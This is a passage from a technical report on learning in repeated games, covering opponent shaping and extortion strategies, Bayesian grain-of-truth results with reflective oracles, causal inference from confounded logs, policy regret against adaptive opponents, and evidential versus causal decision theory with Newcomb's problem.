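Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper succeeded because it had more information than its opponent. They gave an ordinary naive learner a count of the moves in the current episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players still ended up with 1.00. In Chicken, the better-informed player earned 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38, but this advantage came from the starting conditions. When the researchers changed the letters that stood for the opponent's moves, which changed the opponent's initial behaviour, the better-informed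 player earned only 1.00 and the opponent 3.00. The experiments do not show whether larger models are harder to shape, or what would happen if the players could talk.

### Cooperation from a mixed pool of opponents

These methods divide the agents into naive learners, which update often, and shapers, which update rarely. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that this division is unnecessary, because an agent with a memory can be both. It uses its memory to adapt to the opponent within a game, without changing its weights. Training changes the weights between games, and can teach the agent to exploit the way its opponents adapt.

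Weis and colleagues trained such agents on a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both players scored 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the cooperator scored −1. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent. The fixed opponents had the same five kinds of probability as the policies in Foerster and colleagues' experiment, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agents had to infer from the moves which kind of opponent they faced.

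The experiments compared two training methods. A2C, a standard method, adjusts the policy directly without predicting the opponent. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI) trains a recurrent network to predict everything in the game, including the agent's own actions. The network first trains on 200,000 games between random fixed players. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds for each option, then shifts the network's predicted action probabilities towards the option with the higher simulated reward. It plays 20,000 games this way, retrains the network on all the games so far, and repeats the cycle 30 times.

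With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then changed the training in two ways to find out why. In one version, they told each agent at the start of the game whether its opponent was a learning agent or a fixed player, and gave it the five probabilities of any fixed player. In the other, they removed the fixed players, so the agents met only other learning agents. (For PPI, they also replaced the initial training games with sequences of random moves.) Both changes led to mutual defection. The agents cooperated only when they had to work out whom they were playing, and having fixed players among their opponents gave them a reason to learn to do this.

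The explanation that Weis and colleagues give depends on extortion. An extortionate policy rewards the other player for cooperating but keeps most of the gain for itself. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such policies in 2012. With the payoffs of this report's repeated game (3, 0, 5 and 1), one of them is as follows:

| Previous round | Extorter's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
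| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Over a long game, a player who always defects against this policy earns 1 per round, while one who always cooperates earns 1.91, the most anyone can earn against it. The extorter earns 3.73 against the cooperator. A player who adapts to maximize its own reward will therefore learn to cooperate, even though the extorter earns nearly twice as much.

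Weis and colleagues tested each step of their explanation separately with PPI agents. They first trained an agent only against random fixed players and found that it learned to identify its opponent and switch to the best response within a single game. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, using the frozen agent's tendency to adapt. Finally, they took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within each game and then, as their weights changed, from one game to the next.

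Two players who rigidly followed the policy in the table would get stuck defecting, because neither would ever cooperate after both had defected. According to Weis and colleagues, the trained agents avoid this because each still adapts during the game, so each agent's attempt at extortion makes the other more likely to cooperate. This also suggests why identifying the opponent in advance led to defection. An agent that knows it faces another learner can defect from the first round without first finding out how the opponent responds, so the opponent has no adaptation to exploit.

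The last step was less reliable with A2C, where pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. All the experiments used one game and small networks. Weis and colleagues see training against diverse opponents as a promising route to cooperation between larger models, which already adapt to their context, but did not test this. When only one agent shaped the other, in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments with language models, the opponent cooperated and got almost nothing in return.

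PPI agents that cooperate may also be wrong about what would happen if they stopped. Weis and colleagues analyse the points where training could settle, and find that even a network that perfectly predicts the agents' actual games can make false predictions about moves that nobody makes. An agent might keep cooperating because it expects a punishment that would never come, and as long as it cooperates, it never finds out that it is wrong.

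### When two Bayesian players predict each other

LOLA and its successors start from particular learning rules. Game theorists have studied what happens when every player is an ideal Bayesian who predicts the others and plays the best response to those predictions. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the policies the others actually follow. Near such an equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own policy. The theorem assumes that the players repeat the same game forever, know its payoffs and choose their policies independently.

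A grain of truth in the prior limits a learner's total forecasting error. Let w be the prior probability of the true model. The learner's forecast for any sequence of moves is an average over its models, weighted by their prior probabilities, so it is at least w times the true probability. If the error in each round is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the forecast, the expected total error cannot exceed ln(1/w), however long the game lasts. For w = 1/1,000, the limit is 6.9. Forecasting cooperation with probability 0.9 when the true probability is 0.1 adds 1.76 to the total, so on average the learner can make only about four errors of that size. In the long run, its forecasts of the other players' moves must become accurate. Since each player chooses the best response to nearly correct forecasts, their policies come close to an equilibrium.

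The calculation covers only the moves the players actually make. It gives no guarantee about how the other player would respond to an action the learner never takes.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the theorem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy on the players' list cooperates until some round t, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The list has one policy for every t, and one that never defects first. A Bayes-optimal player with a prior over this list cooperates until it thinks the other is too likely to defect soon, and then defects forever. That policy is also on the list, so each player's prior gives some probability to the other's actual policy. The two end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

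If the players add tit-for-tat to the list, this no longer works. A player who may be facing tit-for-tat can have reason to cooperate again after a round of defection, to see whether the other player will too. None of the policies on the list does this, so the best response to the list is no longer on it. Adding that policy would change the best response again. In general, a Bayesian player has to be more complex than the agents it models, and two players cannot each be more complex than the other.

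John Nachbar (1997, 2005) and Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) published impossibility results on this problem. Leike and colleagues summarize these results as lists of properties that a class of policies cannot have all at once if it contains a grain of truth. They write that before their own work, only small examples such as the list above were known to satisfy this condition.

The game of matching pennies shows where the conflict comes from. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player is certain what the other will choose and plays the best response. Their predictions can't both be right, because the choices would then have to both match and differ. Both players can predict correctly and play best responses only if each chooses heads with probability 1/2. But a player who expects the other to choose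 heads half the time has the same expected reward from either choice, so maximizing expected reward gives it no reason to randomize evenly.

### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Each question names a program, an input and a number p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, it can answer at random. (It also has some freedom when the program might run forever.)

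This freedom prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so either answer is allowed.

The same method works for matching pennies. Each player asks the oracle which choice has the higher expected reward and makes that choice. If the first player were more likely to choose heads, the second would always choose tails, and the first would then always choose tails, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out a preference for tails. The only consistent solution is for each player to choose heads with probability 1/2, which the oracle produces by answering randomly.

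Leike and colleagues consider every policy that a program with access to a reflective oracle can carry out. This class contains all computable policies. They prove that it also contains a Bayes-optimal policy for every prior over the class that such a program can approximate from below, including a prior that gives more weight to simpler models. A player can therefore give positive probability to other players who reason exactly as it does. No computer can run a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that one is limit-computable, which means a program can keep revising its answers until they are arbitrarily close to the oracle's, though it can't determine how close they are at any given time.

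Combined with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, this should mean that Bayesian players in a known repeated game approach equilibrium. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), who include two of the three original researchers, write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper did not fully prove this, because it focused on games the players do not know. They prove it for known games, and correct and extend several of the earlier results.

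If the players must also learn the game, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues describe two players who play matching pennies without knowing its rules. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. The second could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads, but its prior assigns very high probability to receiving zero reward forever if it departs from its present policy. The first player's prior is just as dogmatic. Both players correctly predict what happens as long as they continue, and because neither ever deviates, neither learns that deviating is safe.

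Posterior sampling avoids this trap because its random draws keep the players exploring. Leike and colleagues prove that if every player samples this way over the class, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of the best response approaches 1 for any ε > 0. Posterior sampling did worse than the Bayes-optimal policy in the six-round game, but its extra exploration can prevent a permanent mistake in an endless one. However, the players still don't learn to predict how others would respond after histories that never occur.

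Agents can also reach a bad equilibrium. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that two players who use posterior sampling may never cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium too. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance. The convergence theorems don't determine which equilibrium the agents reach, but the experiments with mixed pools address this question.

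The theorems also leave open how long learning takes for agents that people can build. Under Solomonoff's prior, which gives a model of K bits a weight of 2^(−K), the total error is at most K ln 2. For an opponent whose description takes 1,000 bits, the limit is 693, which allows nearly 400 rounds in which the learner forecasts cooperation at 0.9 when the true probability is 0.1. A trained neural network's weights may take up far more than 1,000 bits, but the program that trained it can be much shorter, so a learner with a prior over ways of learning may reach an accurate forecast sooner than one with a prior over finished policies.

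## What data reveal the effect of an action on another agent

Most of the learners described so far find out how another agent responds by acting and observing the response. A learner may instead have only a log of how other people acted, and it can then reach the wrong conclusion no matter how long the log is.

### Adjusting a log for a common cause

Suppose two traders deal once a day, and the first moves before the second. Every morning both read the same market report, which is good on half of all days. Each cooperates with probability 0.95 on good days and 0.05 on bad ones, and ignores the other's moves. In a log of their moves, the second trader cooperates on 90.5% of the days when the first cooperated (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05) and on 9.5% of the days when the first defected. These are almost exactly the figures for the responsive player in the repeated game. But if a learner took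 the first trader's place and chose its moves without looking at the report, the second trader would cooperate half the time after either move.

If the log includes the market reports, the learner can get the right answer from the adjustment formula:

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | a, z) P(z),

summed over the circumstances z, which here are good and bad reports. The learner works out how often the second trader cooperates after move a on good days and on bad days separately. It then averages the two rates according to how common good and bad days are overall. For defection, this gives 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5. The raw figure of 9.5% is an average of the same two rates, but it gives bad days a weight of 95%, because 95% of the days when the first trader defected were bad.

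The formula works only if the log records the confounder. Adjusting for every recorded variable can also bias the estimate, because some may be effects of the action. If the second trader complains after a defection and then retaliates, comparing only days with the same complaints would hide part of the effect the learner wants to measure.

The log must also contain every action in every circumstance. To estimate how the second trader replies to a defection on a good day, the learner needs days when the first trader defected despite a good report. These make up 2.5% of the log. Without such days, the learner would know only the reply on bad days, and P(cooperate | do(defect)) could be anything from 0.025 to 0.525.

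The learner can also calculate bounds when the market report is missing from the log. On the days when the first trader defected, an intervention to make him defect would have changed nothing. The second trader cooperated on 9.5% of those days, which is 4.75% of all days. On the other half of the days, the second trader might have answered a defection with cooperation every time or never. The probability of cooperation after do(defect) is therefore between 0.0475 and 0.5475. In general,

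P(o, a) ≤ P(o | do(a)) ≤ P(o, a) + 1 − P(a).

For do(cooperate), the bounds are 0.4525 and 0.9525. Choosing to cooperate instead of defecting might therefore raise the second trader's rate of cooperation by as much as 90.5 percentage points or lower it by as much as 9.5. With two possible moves, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero. Without further assumptions, the learner can therefore never establish from a log with an unknown confounder that the choice of move has any effect on average. If the learner knows that the second trader would never punish cooperation, it can rule out the negative part of the range.

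A learner can distinguish between explanations that fit the log equally well by taking a few actions itself. Suppose the log fits equally well whether the second trader copies the first or both follow a hidden report, and the learner initially thinks copying is four times as likely. The learner then takes the first trader's place and defects on six days picked at random, and the second trader cooperates on three of them. This result is about 25 times as likely if the traders were following a report than if the second was copying the first, so the odds are now about six to one in favor of the report. Bareinboim and colleagues treat learning from confounded records and later experiments as a separate problem, which they call offline-to-online learning.

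### Why a learner's own data are different

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that an agent that learns from its own actions does not need to correct for confounding. In one of their examples, hockey players near the goal shoot only when they are healthy, and a shot goes in only if the shooter is healthy and the goalkeeper is not. Each is healthy with probability 1/2. A coach who doesn't know who is injured sees half of the shots from near the goal go in. But if the coach orders a player there to shoot, the chance of a goal is only 1/4, because the player may be injured. The player knows whether she is healthy, and if she is, her chance of scoring from near the goal is 1/2 whether she decided to shoot or someone told her to.

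In general, P(o | a, x) equals P(o | do(a), x) if x includes every direct cause of the action. A learner that acts on its own observations has those causes in its records. This is still true when it explores. Many programs explore by taking a random action with a small probability and otherwise following their current policy, and both choices depend only on what the program has observed. Schulte and Poupart extend the argument to other people's records when there is no hidden information. For example, AlphaGo could learn from the games of Go masters because everything relevant was on the board.

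The argument holds only if the learner records the observations it acted on. Suppose it defects only against players who seem easygoing, and records the defections but not the impressions that led to them. Its log is then confounded, and it will overestimate how readily players in general forgive defection.

Even good data from the learner's own actions leave some causal questions unanswered. Suppose the learner knows that a responsive player copies either move, cooperation or defection, with probability 0.9. The learner defects, and the player then defects. The probability that this player would have cooperated if the learner had is between 0.89 and 1, depending on whether the player's random lapses would have been the same in both cases. Schulte and Poupart call this a hindsight question, and show that answering it requires a model of the mechanism even when the learner acts for itself.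 To choose its next move, however, the learner needs only a forecast of the player's response to each option.

### Exploration that the other agent can foresee

Schulte and Poupart model the environment as a process in which the state and the action determine the probabilities of what comes next. Another agent might also be able to predict the learner's exploration. For example, the learner might pick its moves in the repeated game with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a random-looking sequence. If the other player has found out the seed, it could compute each move in advance and match it with probability 0.9.

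The learner's data now show the other player cooperating in 90% of the rounds in which the learner cooperates and 10% of those in which it defects. The players move at the same time, so neither move can affect the other, but the seed influences both. From these data, the learner would expect to earn 2.7 in the current round by cooperating and 1.4 by defecting. If the learner ignored the generator for one round without warning, the other player would cooperate with probability 0.5 whatever the learner did. Cooperating would then earn 1.5 on average and defecting 3.

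The seed is a cause of the learner's action, so by Schulte and Poupart's condition, the learner has to adjust for it. The learner can condition on the seed, but adjustment also requires data on both moves given the seed. Because the seed determines the move in each round, the learner has no record of what happens when it makes the other one. The learner can solve this problem by using randomness that the other player cannot predict, such as physical noise measured after the other player has committed to a move. If the learner can't hide its choice, it has to decide which pair of forecasts to use, which is a problem for decision theory.

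The other agent may also foresee the learner's probabilities without foreseeing its individual choices. EXP3, a standard algorithm for choosing repeatedly among several levers, calculates the probability of pulling each lever from past results. An opponent who repeats this calculation can make the loss from each lever equal to the probability that EXP3 will pull it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, show that EXP3 then ends up pulling all levers equally often and loses at a constant rate. An agent that pulled the same lever every time would have lost almost nothing per round in the long run. EXP3's random draws are unconfounded, so its data correctly show the current loss from each lever, but not how the opponent would have treated an agent that chose differently.

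### Actions that nobody tries

Data from the learner's own actions still show responses only to the actions it takes. In the repeated game, even a million rounds of cooperation would not change the prior odds between the responsive and unconditional models.

The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine called this situation a self-confirming equilibrium in 1993. Each player follows the best policy given its beliefs, which are correct about everything the players' actual moves reveal but may be wrong about the rest. The result need not be a Nash equilibrium. A learner wrongly convinced that an unconditional player is responsive can cooperate forever and earn 2.7 per round, although it would earn 4.6 by defecting.

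Whether a false belief survives depends on which action it leads to. In Halpern and colleagues' example of the tribe, the false belief keeps the tribe from ever skipping its ritual, which is the action that would expose the belief. They contrast this with a story about a governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras because he expected it to reduce their number. People bred cobras for the money, and many escaped, so the governor's own action exposed his false belief.

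Trying every action may not reveal their effects either, if the true model is missing from the prior. In another of Halpern and colleagues' examples, an agent believes that one of two actions succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both succeed 50% of the time. When the agent takes the first action, the results suggest that the second is better, so it switches. The results of the second action then suggest that the first is better, and the agent keeps switching forever.

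Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that suspects its list of models is incomplete. It gives each action a probability ξ of an outcome that none of its models can explain, and a value v* to discovering something unforeseen. The value of an action is then

ξv* + (1 − ξ) × (its value according to the known models).

This agent sometimes tries an action that its models predict will do poorly, but mainly when its familiar options yield low rewards. A learner that receives a steady reward of 2.7 per round might still never discover that 4.6 was available.

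### A test that does permanent damage

The obvious remedy is to test actions whose effects are unknown. With only the responsive and unconditional models, a single test defection lowered the agent's score by only 0.5 points, even against a responsive player.

A third possible model is the grim player, which cooperates with probability 0.9 until the learner first defects and with probability 0.1 afterward. Once the learner has defected against a grim player, its best response is to keep defecting, which earns 1.4 points per round instead of 2.7. The learner therefore loses 1.3 points in every remaining round by running the test, and the one-time gain of 1.9 points from the first defection offsets fewer than two rounds of that loss.

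| Average reward per round in a long game | Responsive player | Unconditional player | Grim player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defect | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Defect once, then adapt to the replies | 2.7 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Best policy for someone who knows the type | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.7 |

A responsive player and a grim one both defect with probability 0.9 in reply to the test, so that reply does not distinguish them. To tell them apart, the learner has to cooperate again and see whether the other player returns to cooperating. The learner loses another 1.1 points on each attempt if the other player is grim.

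No policy does well against all three models. Let x be the average share of the game that passes before the learner first defects, with x = 1 if it never does. Until then, grim and unconditional players behave identically, so the learner can't time its first defection differently for the two. Over a long game, compared with the best policy for each opponent, the learner loses about 1.3(1 − x) points per round against a grim player and 1.9x against an unconditional one. If x is 0.41, both losses are about 0.77. Any other value of x makes one of them larger, so no learner can guarantee an average loss below 0.77 per round, however long the game lasts or however well the learner analyzes the data.

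### Regret that includes the other agent's reactions

Researchers usually measure this kind of loss as regret, the difference between the learner's reward and the reward it would have received by taking the best single action throughout. The standard definition assumes that the opponent would have made the same moves in either case. Arora and colleagues point out that this describes a strange situation in which the opponent reacts to the learner's actual moves while the learner secretly makes different ones.

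In the repeated game, a learner that always defects has no regret by this definition against any opponent, because defecting earns more than cooperating in any single round. Against a responsive player, the learner earns 1.4 per round. Cooperating would have earned it only 0.3 if the other player's moves had stayed the same, but that player would have responded differently, and a learner that always cooperated would have earned 2.7.

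Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, which takes the opponent's reactions into account. Let r_t(a_1, …, a_t) be the reward in round t after the actions a_1 to a_t. In terms of rewards instead of the losses that they use, the policy regret after T rounds is

max over a of Σ r_t(a, …, a) − E[Σ r_t(a_1, …, a_t)],

where both sums run over all T rounds and E is the average over the learner's random choices. Standard regret has r_t(a_1, …, a_(t−1), a) in the first sum. In the example above, the policy regret is 1.3 per round.

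No learner can keep its policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose the learner makes some first move with probability p above zero, and the opponent punishes that move by making the learner lose 1 point in every later round, whatever it does. After any other first move, the learner loses nothing. Its expected loss then grows by p every round after the first, although it would have lost nothing by always playing any one other move. Its standard regret is zero, because once the first move is made, every move in a later round leads to the same loss.

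A learner can achieve low policy regret if the opponent's memory is bounded, meaning that the opponent's behavior depends only on the learner's current move and previous m moves. The learner divides the game into batches longer than m, repeats one move throughout each batch, and gives only the average reward to an ordinary learning algorithm. Against a responsive player, a batch of ten defections earns at most 1.72 per round on average, because only the first defection can benefit from earlier cooperation. A batch of ten cooperations earns at least 2.46. The algorithm can therefore learn that cooperation earns more, which it could not have learned from single-round rewards.

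With a fixed number of possible actions, this method has a total policy regret of order T^(2/3), so the learner needs eight times as many rounds to halve its average regret. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) reports that later work proved a matching lower bound for this kind of problem.

A limit on memory excludes more opponents than it seems to. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) gives a guarantee for repeated games that compares the learner only with fixed actions. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) criticize this restriction in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, and also point out that one early move can affect play long after every player's memory has dropped it. For example, a grim player that makes no random mistakes needs to remember only one round, since it can cooperate if both players cooperated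 in the last round and defect otherwise. After the learner first defects, the grim player's own defections keep the punishment going.

Liu and colleagues define a version of policy regret that compares the learner with policies that can react to the history, such as tit-for-tat. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who minimize standard regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round, while two who play tit-for-tat earn 0.6 each. Tit-for-tat counts as a success under the new measure. In the worst case, policy regret still grows in proportion to the length of the game, unless the players behave similarly after similar histories.

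### Opponents whose responses a learner can predict

Nguyen-Tang and Arora study policy regret in Markov games, where the players' moves also change a shared state. Play consists of many fixed-length episodes, with finitely many states and learner actions. The opponent may respond to the learner's whole policy. Their results show how much of the opponent's behavior must stay constant for the learner to learn from it efficiently.

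If the opponent's memory is unlimited, the average regret per episode may never shrink. If its memory is bounded but it can change its rule from one episode to the next, the number of episodes required can grow exponentially with H, even if the opponent ignores the learner completely.

An opponent can be too hard to learn about even if it follows one fixed rule and reacts only to the learner's current policy. It may respond to two almost identical policies in completely different ways, so the learner may have to try nearly every policy. With two actions, three states and five steps, there are 2^15, or 32,768, deterministic policies. Revealing the opponent's strategy after every episode would not help, because the learner would still not know how the opponent responds to untried policies.

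Nguyen-Tang and Arora get around this by assuming that the opponent is consistent. If two of the learner's policies choose the same action in a given state and step, the opponent responds to both in the same way there. In the example, this leaves the learner only 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 response distributions to learn. Its total regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so it needs four times as many episodes to halve its average regret. This rate is better than T^(2/3) because the opponent's rule stays fixed, whereas the opponents of Arora and colleagues can also change from round to round.

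Nguyen-Tang and Arora defend the assumption by arguing that a self-interested opponent would play consistently. But an opponent that plans ahead doesn't always do so. Whether a driver speeds up on the way to a junction may depend on what he expects the other car to do there. Two policies for the other car that differ only at the junction could then make him drive differently well before it. They also leave open which conditions on the opponent are necessary for learning, and their algorithms have to search an exponentially large set of policies.

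*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) obtains the same square-root rate when the learner sees only part of the state. It assumes that the opponent's response changes smoothly with the learner's policy, instead of assuming consistency. The algorithm considers every model that fits the data well enough and chooses the policy with the highest reward under the most favorable of them. It then keeps this policy for a run of episodes and discards the data from the first m − 1, which give the opponent time to adjust.

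A model can fit all the data from earlier policies and still be wrong about what happens under a new one. Arora's learner therefore compares the model with the new data after every episode and drops the policy once the evidence against the model is strong enough. He proves that without this check, the learner could follow a bad policy for a constant fraction of all episodes.

The number of episodes required depends on the Eluder dimension of the set of models. Roughly, this is the largest number of policies the learner could try in a row and mispredict the result each time, even though its model fitted all the earlier results. Arora proves that regret must grow at least as fast as the square root of the product of this dimension and the number of episodes, even if the opponent always does the same thing.

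The guarantee requires that the true model is in the set and that the opponent's memory is bounded or fades quickly, which excludes the grim player. In the repeated game, the unconditional model is the most favorable because the learner can earn 4.6 per round under it. A learner that planned for the best case would therefore defect at once. Against a grim player, it would soon notice its mistake but could not undo the damage.

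### What a prior can supply when data are missing

When the learner has no data on an action, it can still choose by weighing the possible outcomes with its prior. In a long game with three possible types, a test gains 1.9 points per round if the player is unconditional and loses 1.3 if the player is grim. It makes almost no difference to the average if the player is responsive. The learner should therefore test if

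1.9 × P(unconditional) > 1.3 × P(grim).

If these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, the expected gain is 0.57 and the expected loss is 0.26, so the learner should defect. If they are 0.2 and 0.3, the expected gain is 0.38 and the expected loss is 0.39, so it should cooperate. Cooperation never changes the ratio between the two probabilities, so a learner that starts just below the threshold will stay there for the whole game.

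The prior can also include evidence from other players. A defection against one grim player ruins the relationship with that player only, so a learner that expects to meet many players can risk testing some of them. Suppose it tests 20 and finds 14 responsive, 4 unconditional and 2 grim. If it started with one imaginary player of each type, its probabilities for the next player are 5/23 for unconditional and 3/23 for grim. The expected gain from a test is then 0.41 and the expected loss 0.17, so it should test the next player too. This assumes that the next player comes from the same population, and that the learner did not choose whom to test based on some sign of their type that it failed to record.

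The prior can't make up for the missing observation, but a learner can find out how much its decision depends on the prior by repeating the calculation with other reasonable priors. In this game, the predicted probability of cooperation after a first defection can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the prior.

If a learner assigns probabilities of 0.5 to responsive, 0.3 to unconditional and 0.2 to grim, its forecast is 0.34. A second learner that had seen 1,000 players' replies to a first defection might also forecast 0.34 for the next player, but it would base that number on how a population has behaved rather than on an average of three guesses.

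## How decision theory treats uncertainty about another agent's response

In the previous section, a player who knew the seed of the learner's random number generator matched its moves nine times in ten. The learner's records show that it earned more when it cooperated, but it would earn more by defecting if it chose its move independently of the seed. Both forecasts are correct, so the learner can't work out what to do by collecting more data. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the best expected outcome given that one performs it, so a learner that follows EDT will cooperate. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects, so a learner that follows CDT will defect.

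### Dependency hypotheses and environment models

In 1981, the philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory*, defined the value of an act A as

U(A) = Σ P(K) V(A & K),

summed over dependency hypotheses K. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a dependency hypothesis is a maximally specific proposition about how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present acts. P(K) is the probability the agent gives to K, and V(A & K) is the value of doing A if K is true.

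For Lewis, each hypothesis amounts to a list, as Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* (2024), explains. The list has one entry for every available act, which gives the chances of the possible results if the agent were to perform that act. An environment model contains the same information. Let o stand for everything that follows an action a, and r(a, o) for the total reward. A Bayesian learner values the action at

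Σ P(m | history) × [Σ P(o | m, history, a) r(a, o)],

where the outer sum runs over models m and the inner one over results o. The posterior probability of the model is P(K), and the part in brackets is V(A & K).

The learner in the repeated game was therefore already using Lewis's formula. For example, when it considered a test defection at even odds, it averaged the values under the two models to get 0.5 × 4.9 + 0.5 × 7.3 = 6.1.

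This works only if the model's probabilities describe the effects of interventions. A sequence model that treats its own moves as if an expert had chosen them is therefore not a dependency hypothesis, even though it has the same inputs and outputs as one.

Lewis's hypotheses give the chances of different results because there may be no fact about exactly what would have happened. An earlier version of CDT, which Robert Stalnaker suggested to Lewis in a 1972 letter, used the probability that a given result would follow if the agent performed the act. Gallow shows how this can go wrong with a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If the agent doesn't take the bet, nobody tosses the coin, and it may be true neither that the agent would have lost $99 nor that it would have lost $100. Both claims then have probability zero, so the formula gives the bet a value of zero even though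 it loses money either way. With Lewis's chances of 1/2 each, the bet is worth −$99.50. The same problem could arise with a player who copies the learner's moves nine times in ten, since there may be no fact about how that player would have answered a move the learner never made.

Brian Skyrms proposed a version in which the hypotheses describe everything relevant that the agent cannot influence. In the repeated game, this includes the other player's type. Gallow proves that, under certain conditions, each act has the same value in Skyrms's version as in Lewis's. One of these conditions is that each hypothesis, together with the act, determines the chances of every result.

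### When an act is evidence

EDT replaces the probability of each hypothesis with its probability given the act:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) V(A & K).

The two values of an act therefore differ by Σ [P(K | A) − P(K)] V(A & K). They are equal for all possible payoffs if and only if P(K | A) = P(K) for every K, that is, when performing the act gives no evidence about which hypothesis is true. For particular payoffs, they can also be equal because the terms of the sum cancel. Even when the values differ, both theories may rank the same act highest.

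When the learner chooses its moves from the history alone, its moves are not evidence about the other player's type, so EDT and CDT agree. But the learner's move is evidence about what the player with the seed will do. One dependency hypothesis is that this player will cooperate in the current round whatever the learner does, and another is that the player will defect whatever the learner does. Each has a probability of 1/2 before the learner knows its own move, but the first has a probability of 0.9 given that the learner cooperates.

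Critics of EDT often use medical examples. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter in Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook on rational choice, describes someone who believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but that one gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Smoking is worth 1 to this person and cancer −10. The probability of cancer is 0.8 if they smoke and 0.2 if they don't. Under EDT, smoking is worth −7 and not smoking −2, so they should give up smoking. Smoking is better by 1 under CDT, because it doesn't change the chance of cancer.

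Defenders of EDT reply that the person can already feel the desire to smoke. Once they have taken that desire into account, the person learns nothing more about the gene by acting on it, so EDT also permits smoking. Philosophers call this the tickle defense. It resembles Schulte and Poupart's condition for learning from one's own actions, since an agent can't learn about a hidden cause from its action if it has already observed everything that led to the action.

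The defense doesn't help when another agent's behavior depends on a prediction of the choice. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes a homeowner who has heard a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest blackmailer knows whether the rumor is true and can predict what she will do. He sends her a letter, which asks for $1,000, only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not pay.

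Once she has the letter, paying would be excellent evidence that her house is sound, so EDT recommends paying, even though paying doesn't get rid of termites. If one house in ten has termites, homeowners who would pay on receiving the letter lose an average of $100,900, compared with $100,000 for those who would refuse, because the would-be payers with sound houses get the letter and pay.

### Newcomb's problem

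Robert Nozick published the best-known case of this kind, Newcomb's problem, in 1969 and named it after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted the agent would take both.

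| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let p be the probability that the prediction is correct, whichever choice the agent makes. By the EDT formula, the opaque box alone is worth 1,000,000p. Both boxes are worth

1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p.

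Taking one box is better if 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, so the predictor's accuracy, p, must exceed 50.05%, barely better than a coin toss. At 95% accuracy, taking one box has an expected value of $950,000, and taking both has an expected value of $51,000.

Let c be the probability that the opaque box contains the million. Under CDT, the agent's choice can't affect c, so taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $1,000,000c, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000c + $1,000. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of c, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't change CDT's recommendation.

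People who favor taking one box point out that those who do almost always leave with $1 million, while those who take both usually leave with $1,000. Schwarz's chapter gives the causal theorist's reply that business-class passengers are also richer than average, but flying business class didn't make them rich. People who take one box do well because the predictor gave them a full box, and they would have left with $1,000 more if they had taken both. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whether the opaque one was full or empty.

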